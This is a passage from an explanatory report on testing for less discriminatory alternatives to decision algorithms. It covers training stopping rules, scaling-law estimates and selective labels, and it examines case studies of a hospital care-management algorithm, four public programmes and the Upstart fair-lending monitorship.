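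The analyst can also test whether the disparity falls by at least a chosen amount. US appeals courts disagree about whether the size of a disparity matters in employment cases. In a 2017 count that Auerbach and colleagues cite, six federal circuits considered practical significance and three opposed doing so.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove that no alternative exists. The sample may be too small, or the search method may have missed a good candidate. Auerbach and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis for a hospital's algorithm that selects patients for extra care.

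### When a firm can stop training

Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule that compares the expected gain from one more model with a threshold. The threshold is the cost of training a model divided by the value of reducing disparity by one unit. If a model costs $100 to train and a one-point reduction is worth $10,000, the threshold is 0.01 points.

The expected gain has two parts:

expected gain = (chance that the next model beats the best so far) × (average improvement if it does)

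The improvement cannot be larger than the lowest disparity so far, because disparity cannot fall below zero. For the first part, suppose the firm has trained t models independently with the same procedure. The next model is as likely as any of the others to be the best of all t + 1, so its average chance of beating them is 1/(t + 1). But the firm may have been unlucky so far, in which case the chance is higher. Hays and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance never exceeds:

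p = 1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

for any t from 2 upwards. The bound holds for every t at once, so the firm can look at its results after each model and decide whether to continue. The table uses δ = 0.05 and supposes that the best model so far has a disparity of 5 points.

| Models trained | Average chance of a new best | Upper bound on the chance | Upper bound on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
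| 10 | 9.1% | 44% | 2.2 points |
| 60 | 1.6% | 11% | 0.57 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% | 0.37 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.05 points |

These bounds are conservative, partly because they assume the next improvement could remove all remaining disparity. A firm can halve the bounds if it can assume that models become rarer as disparity approaches zero. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the average improvement from the models already trained, but this made the bounds slightly worse in their experiments.

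The rule assumes that every model is accurate enough to use, so the firm has to discard any that are not. It also covers only one training procedure, so a plaintiff could still find a better model that uses different features or is of a type the procedure never produces.

A further assumption is necessary because the firm sees only measured disparities. On average, the next improvement must be no larger in reality than it appears in the data. This is usually plausible, since the lowest measurements tend to owe the most to luck. (The paper prints the inequality for this assumption the wrong way round, and the proof works only if it is reversed.)

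Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the Adult dataset, employment data from Alabama and mortgage data from New York. They treated each full dataset as the population and gave the firm samples of 3,000 people. For each of 45 samples, they trained 5,000 models of each type. The disparities between white people and everyone else often spanned about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracies usually differed by less than 5.

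About 60 models were enough in these tests, but the rule usually led to training tens more than needed, and even more for logistic regression and the mortgage data. The excess can be much larger if the firm sets a very low threshold. With a best disparity of 5 points, the firm would need nearly 1,000 models to certify a gain below 0.05 points. The cost would hardly matter in these experiments, where training a model cost about $0.00004, but it could be prohibitive for a large neural network.

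In theory, the true expected gain should exceed the bound in at most 5% of runs. But for random forests on the Alabama data, it exceeded the bound in 38% of runs, and in 48% when training also penalised disparity. On the mortgage data, the rate was always below 5%.

Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to the artificial set-up, in which a finite pool of models stands in for all possible ones. But their check of this explanation uses the reversed inequality, so it does not settle the question. The bound itself may also contribute, because it is proportional to the lowest measured disparity. If chance brings that disparity close to zero, the bound also falls close to zero, even when the model's true disparity is several points. This fits the pattern of failures, since average disparities were 3 to 7 points on the Alabama data and 16 to 30 points on the mortgage data.

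### Estimating a large model's frontier from small ones

Cen and colleagues estimate a large model's frontier for a plaintiff who cannot afford to train one. They use a scaling law, a formula that predicts how performance changes with model size and the amount of training data.

They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which is higher the less probability a model gave to what actually happened. In simplified form, the lowest loss at a given disparity is:

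loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + (a curve that depends on disparity and on C₅, C₆ and C₇)

N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training examples. Making the model larger lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape. In one of the fits, C₃ is 0.7, so multiplying N by ten reduces the second term by about 80%.

The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties on disparity, uses them to estimate the formula's seven constants, and then enters the sizes of the disputed model and its training set. If the disputed model's disparity is much higher than the formula predicts for its loss, a less discriminatory alternative probably exists. The plaintiff can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how large a model the employer would need to reach a given combination of loss and disparity.

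The plaintiff needs only the small sample of training data, the estimates of the model's size and training set, and test data. Both sides will normally have used the test data already to argue about disparity and business necessity. The employer or developer does not have to hand over the model. Cen and colleagues cannot say whether courts would accept the result as proof. They suggest that if courts do not, a plaintiff could use it to support a request for more access.

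In theory, estimating the formula's seven constants requires at least seven models. Cen and colleagues trained 300 models for each model size, three at each of 100 penalty settings. Their data consisted of 10,000 artificial people with 20 features each. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of training data, so their experiments do not test the part of the formula that depends on the amount of data.

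The fitted curves were close to the observed frontiers, but several different sets of constants fitted about equally well. The plaintiff has to extrapolate from small models to a large one, where the curves may diverge. Cen and colleagues describe their method as conservative, since the best models anyone has trained are usually worse than the best possible. But they also suggest fitting a curve that lies entirely below the trained models, and an employer could fairly object that nobody has built the models it describes.

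The theory behind the formula assumes that group membership is independent of the other features and lowers the log-odds of a positive outcome by a constant amount. The formula still fitted well in experiments that relaxed the independence assumption. The formula measures disparity by the groups' average predicted probabilities instead of their selection rates. Two models with the same gap in average predicted probabilities can select very different shares of each group once the employer applies a cut-off.

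### Outcomes known only for those selected

A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. This selective labels problem can leave accuracy almost unknown. The lender with 1,000 applicants approved 480 of them, of whom 390 repaid and 90 defaulted. Its accuracy is 91% if all 520 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 39% if all of them would have repaid.

The base rates are just as uncertain. Group 1's could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and group 2's from 22.5% to 92.5%, so the lender cannot tell which group has the higher base rate. The highest accuracy possible with equal selection rates could be anywhere from 73% to 100%. Only the 30-point disparity is certain, because it does not depend on outcomes.

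*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies how to test the null hypothesis that a less discriminatory alternative to the current algorithm does not exist. Such an alternative must be at least as accurate for each of the two groups, have no more disparity, and improve on at least one of these three measures.

The first analysis makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It checks only the case most favourable to the current algorithm, in which that algorithm would have been right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If a challenger makes the same prediction about one of these people, the missing outcome affects both algorithms equally, and if it makes a different prediction, it is counted as wrong. A challenger that is still more accurate in both groups must be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes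 are.

This standard is demanding. Suppose the current algorithm rejects all 100 applicants of a certain type, but loan officers had earlier approved 40 of them and 30 repaid. The other 60 might all have defaulted, so rejecting everyone could be right for 70 of the 100. If the officers had instead approved 80 and 60 had repaid, approving everyone would be right for at least 60, whatever the remaining 20 would have done.

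If the current algorithm is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are, Liu and colleagues can construct a single rule that is more accurate for both groups in every case and has no more disparity. The rule does not use group membership. Finding it requires optimising over only two numbers, which also gives the largest accuracy gain that any such rule can guarantee for both groups.

The main practical limitation is that the method needs some known outcomes, both good and bad, for every type of applicant. A lender that has always followed a strict cut-off has no outcomes for anyone below it, so the method does not apply. Lenders could create suitable data by approving a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off.

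Liu and colleagues also consider the case where outcomes are missing at random, meaning that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay whether or not they got loans. An analyst can then count each borrower as also representing similar people without loans. If 40 of 100 applicants of a type got loans, each borrower counts as 2.5 people. If 30 of the 40 repaid, an estimated 75 of the 100 would repay, so approving the whole type is more accurate than rejecting it. Under the most cautious assumption, the same records led to the opposite conclusion.

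Liu and colleagues provide a full statistical test, with bootstrap critical values, for data missing at random. They warn that this assumption can fail if loan officers relied on interviews or documents that the data do not include. The officers may have approved the more reliable people among applicants with identical records. Assuming that the rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate would then overestimate both their repayment and the accuracy of an alternative classifier that approves more of them.

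Liu and colleagues are still developing the corresponding test for data that may not be missing at random. Their October 2026 draft applies neither approach to real decisions, but they are preparing software and applications.

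## Observation of systems in use

Few organisations let outsiders test alternatives to a system that makes real decisions. Two of the best-documented American cases, a hospital programme and an online lender, attracted attention because critics already suspected bias. They show what a search for alternatives can find, but not how often systems in general have a better one.

### A hospital programme that selected patients by expected cost

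A large academic hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score designed to predict health-care costs, and the hospital automatically enrolled those in the top 3%. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that an algorithm trained to predict health needs would make the proportions of Black and white patients in the programme more equal.

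Auerbach and colleagues used the same data, on 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients, to test whether accuracy and fairness could improve together. Their alternative, a random forest, used 149 recorded features, but not race, to predict how many active chronic illnesses each patient would have the following year. It also selected about 3% of patients. The table shows its average results over seven random splits of the data.

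| | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per enrolled white patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

Auerbach and colleagues count an algorithm as more accurate if the patients it enrols are sicker, and as fairer if the Black and white patients it enrols are about equally sick. An algorithm could be fair by this measure and still enrol a much smaller share of Black patients than of white patients, so these results do not show the gap in selection rates or give a position in the polygon. The original gap in average illness suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place, but it is imperfect evidence, because a single cut-off can also produce unequal averages if illness is more spread out in one group.

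At the 5% significance level, the data support a 64% cut in the gap with no loss of accuracy for either group. A simple linear regression did almost as well as the random forest, with an average gap of 0.29, so the gains probably came from predicting illness instead of cost rather than from an elaborate search. The benchmark searches described earlier kept the prediction target fixed, so they could not have found these gains.

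A better algorithm clearly existed for a hospital that wanted to find its sickest patients, but might not have existed for one that wanted to find its most expensive patients. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the expected costs of enrolled patients, they could no longer show that a better algorithm existed. They had still trained the alternative to predict illness, so a model trained on both aims might do better.

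The alternative was tested only on past records and was not used to select new patients. Auerbach and colleagues argue that a federal agency that funds a hospital could use such a test to reject a claim that accuracy required the disparity. Private plaintiffs cannot bring this kind of claim under the federal funding statute, so enforcement depends largely on whether the agencies are willing to act. The Justice Department has since rescinded its own disparate impact rules for recipients of federal funds.

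### Four public programmes with limited places

A programme that already predicts the right outcome can still change whom it selects by setting a separate threshold for each group. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tried this in four settings where there were more people in need than places, in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*.

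| Programme | Data from | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 2013–2019 | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 2011–2017 | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | 2009–2018 | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students over the usual age for their grade, and others |
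| School crowdfunding, United States | 2010–2014 | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

Disparity was measured by recall, also called the true positive rate, which in Kansas is the share of people heading for jail whom the programme would reach. Without adjustment, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%.

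Rodolfa and colleagues chose thresholds that equalised recall in one year's data without changing the number of places, then applied them to later data. This greatly reduced the disparities. Precision, the share of selected people who were true positives, changed by less than one percentage point in every setting. None of these changes was statistically significant, but each setting had only five to ten later periods, so the tests could easily have missed a small loss. The small size of the changes is therefore better evidence that little precision was lost than their lack of significance is.

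When the number of places is fixed, precision also determines accuracy, and precision is the more sensitive measure. The El Salvador model selected 10,000 students from about 300,000 a year. If its precision fell by one point, it would select 100 fewer future dropouts and 100 more students who would have stayed. These 200 extra errors would lower accuracy by only 0.07 points.

Equal recall does not mean equal selection rates when base rates differ, so these results do not show that the programmes could have equalised selection rates with so little loss of accuracy.

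Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the adjustment lost so little accuracy because places were scarce. Near the top of a ranking, the people just above and just below the cut-off are all fairly likely to be positives, so swapping some of them has little effect on accuracy. They expect larger losses in programmes with more places, or where the features predict much less well for one group. The theory of group thresholds supports this explanation, which they did not test directly.

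In Kansas, choosing the best model for each group separately worked less well for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population in the data, probably because the choice relied on too few cases. After resampling raised that share above 20%, the method performed as well as a single adjusted model.

Rodolfa and colleagues tested the fairness adjustments on historical data, not in working programmes. San Jose confirmed its model's predictive accuracy in a four-month field trial in 2017, but that was not a test of disparity. They compared the adjusted models with the most precise unadjusted model, not with the agency's existing method. The crowdfunding project used public data and had no partner organisation. San Jose's outcome data are also incomplete, because the city learns about a violation only if it inspects the building.

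### The search at Upstart

A consumer lender can't easily use either approach, because it already predicts repayment and setting thresholds by race would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment. It has to look for a better group-blind model, as an independent monitor did for Upstart, an American platform whose model helps banks approve and price loans.

Upstart's model uses education data as well as ordinary credit records. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that such data could disadvantage graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

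Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment that gave minority-serving colleges the same average as other colleges. The monitor did not test whether these changes affected disparities.

Lenders of personal loans usually do not record race, so the monitor estimated it from surnames and addresses. An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. The monitor then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants. A ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.80.

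In early 2021 and again a year later, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. The public reports omit the exact figure, which makes the disparity hard to judge. A ratio of 0.89 means a gap of 5.5 percentage points if the lender approves half of white applicants, but only 1.1 points if it approves a tenth.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search. The monitor removed different combinations of variables from the model, adjusted its settings, retrained it and measured the results. It discarded most candidates because they were too inaccurate or did not improve the approval ratio. Two remained of interest:

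| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error measure combines mistakes in predicting default and in predicting early repayment, which reduces the interest investors receive. Upstart keeps the measure's formula and starting value confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether 4.8 points is a large proportion of the total. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. Model 4 missed more of them but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay.

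The profit estimates probably understate how profitable the alternatives would be. They assume the existing model's predictions are correct, so a loan that this model rates as risky counts as risky even if the borrower would repay. The monitor found that all three models predicted too many defaults among borrowers from 2017 and early 2018.

The selective labels problem affects all three models, because the data covered only people who had received a loan.

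### How much accuracy loss still counts as equal

The monitor considered Model 2 a viable alternative to Upstart's model, although its measured error was higher. To estimate the uncertainty in Upstart's error figure, the monitor split the data into five parts, then repeatedly trained Upstart's model on four and tested it on the fifth. The average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart was already willing to use a model whose error might be 10 points higher than expected, so an alternative within 10 points would serve its business about as well. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

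A test on later loans gave this argument some support. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to remove, and this may have favoured the alternative.

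Upstart objected that the monitor was measuring the wrong uncertainty. When it considers a new model, Upstart tests the old and new models on the same data at least 15 times and examines the differences between them. This is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate, because models tested on the same data share much of their sampling error.

The monitor's rule could let a careless lender accept a larger loss of accuracy than a careful one, because its range narrows as the lender tests more thoroughly. The monitor calculated that with 15 tests the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just qualify. A real loss of accuracy also continues for as long as the model is in use, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many loans.

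But Upstart's approach can make it almost impossible for an alternative to qualify. Developers train the existing model to do well on the chosen error measure, so an alternative trained with another aim will usually do slightly worse. With enough data, even a trivial drop in performance becomes statistically significant. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt less discriminatory models under such a standard.

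A lender can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large a loss would matter to its business, then testing whether the alternative's loss stays below that limit. The monitor noted that some lenders already do this, such as by rejecting any alternative that lowers a standard accuracy measure by more than 5%. Similarly, Upstart typically requires an improvement of at least 1 point before it updates its model, because an update is costly. By that standard, a loss of 4.8 points is not trivial, though a lender could still decide that the fairer approvals are worth it.

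The monitor knew of no court decision on closely comparable facts. It thought a court might well accept its approach, but acknowledged that another court could require an alternative model to match the existing model's measured accuracy.

### Upstart's response

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so Model 2 never went into use. The monitor instead recommended applying the same search to later versions. Upstart adopted the 0.90 threshold and most of the other recommendations but rejected the rule on accuracy. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on that rule.

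Upstart said it had developed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities and helps reduce them during training. Because of the cost, it planned to use this method mainly when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, and a more traditional search when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The public reports therefore contain no before-and-after figures for any model that Upstart used.

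Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of government affairs, said that the company's measures "achieve the same fairness objectives as those recommended by the Monitor", according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024). Hoopes also said that the monitor had confirmed the absence of pricing disparities, although it had found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants that were below its threshold for concern.

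Hoopes also told American Banker that bank regulators had given no sign of accepting less accurate predictions of credit risk. Stephen Hayes, who led the law firm's part of the monitoring, replied that a model's accuracy varies in use anyway, so a difference of half a percentage point during development is unlikely to determine whether a lender makes a profit.

In a later post, *The State of Fair-Lending Testing*, Upstart asked regulators to set a common disparity threshold, perhaps 0.8, and a test for how much accuracy a lender should give up. The CFPB is now unlikely to provide either, since it no longer accepts disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

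### Results that lenders choose to publish

Relman Colfax suspects that many other companies would have refused to share as much as Upstart did. A lender that looks for a better alternative model and finds none has little reason to announce it. A lender that finds one but doesn't use it has even less reason to, because a plaintiff could cite that model in court. Published results therefore probably make alternatives look easier to find than they are.

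When companies publish their successes, they rarely report both accuracy and disparity. Upstart told American Banker that its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 36% lower. But Upstart built the traditional model itself, without knowing all the details of the models other lenders use. The comparison also leaves out how many more white applicants Upstart's model approves.

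Verity Credit Union in Seattle made 177% more loans to Black people in its first year with a model from the software company Zest AI, and reported that default rates had been normal so far. Loans to Hispanic people rose by 158% and approvals of women by 194%. Some of this growth may reflect more applicants. Even if it does not, the racial gap narrowed only if approvals of white applicants grew more slowly, and the published figures do not include those approvals.
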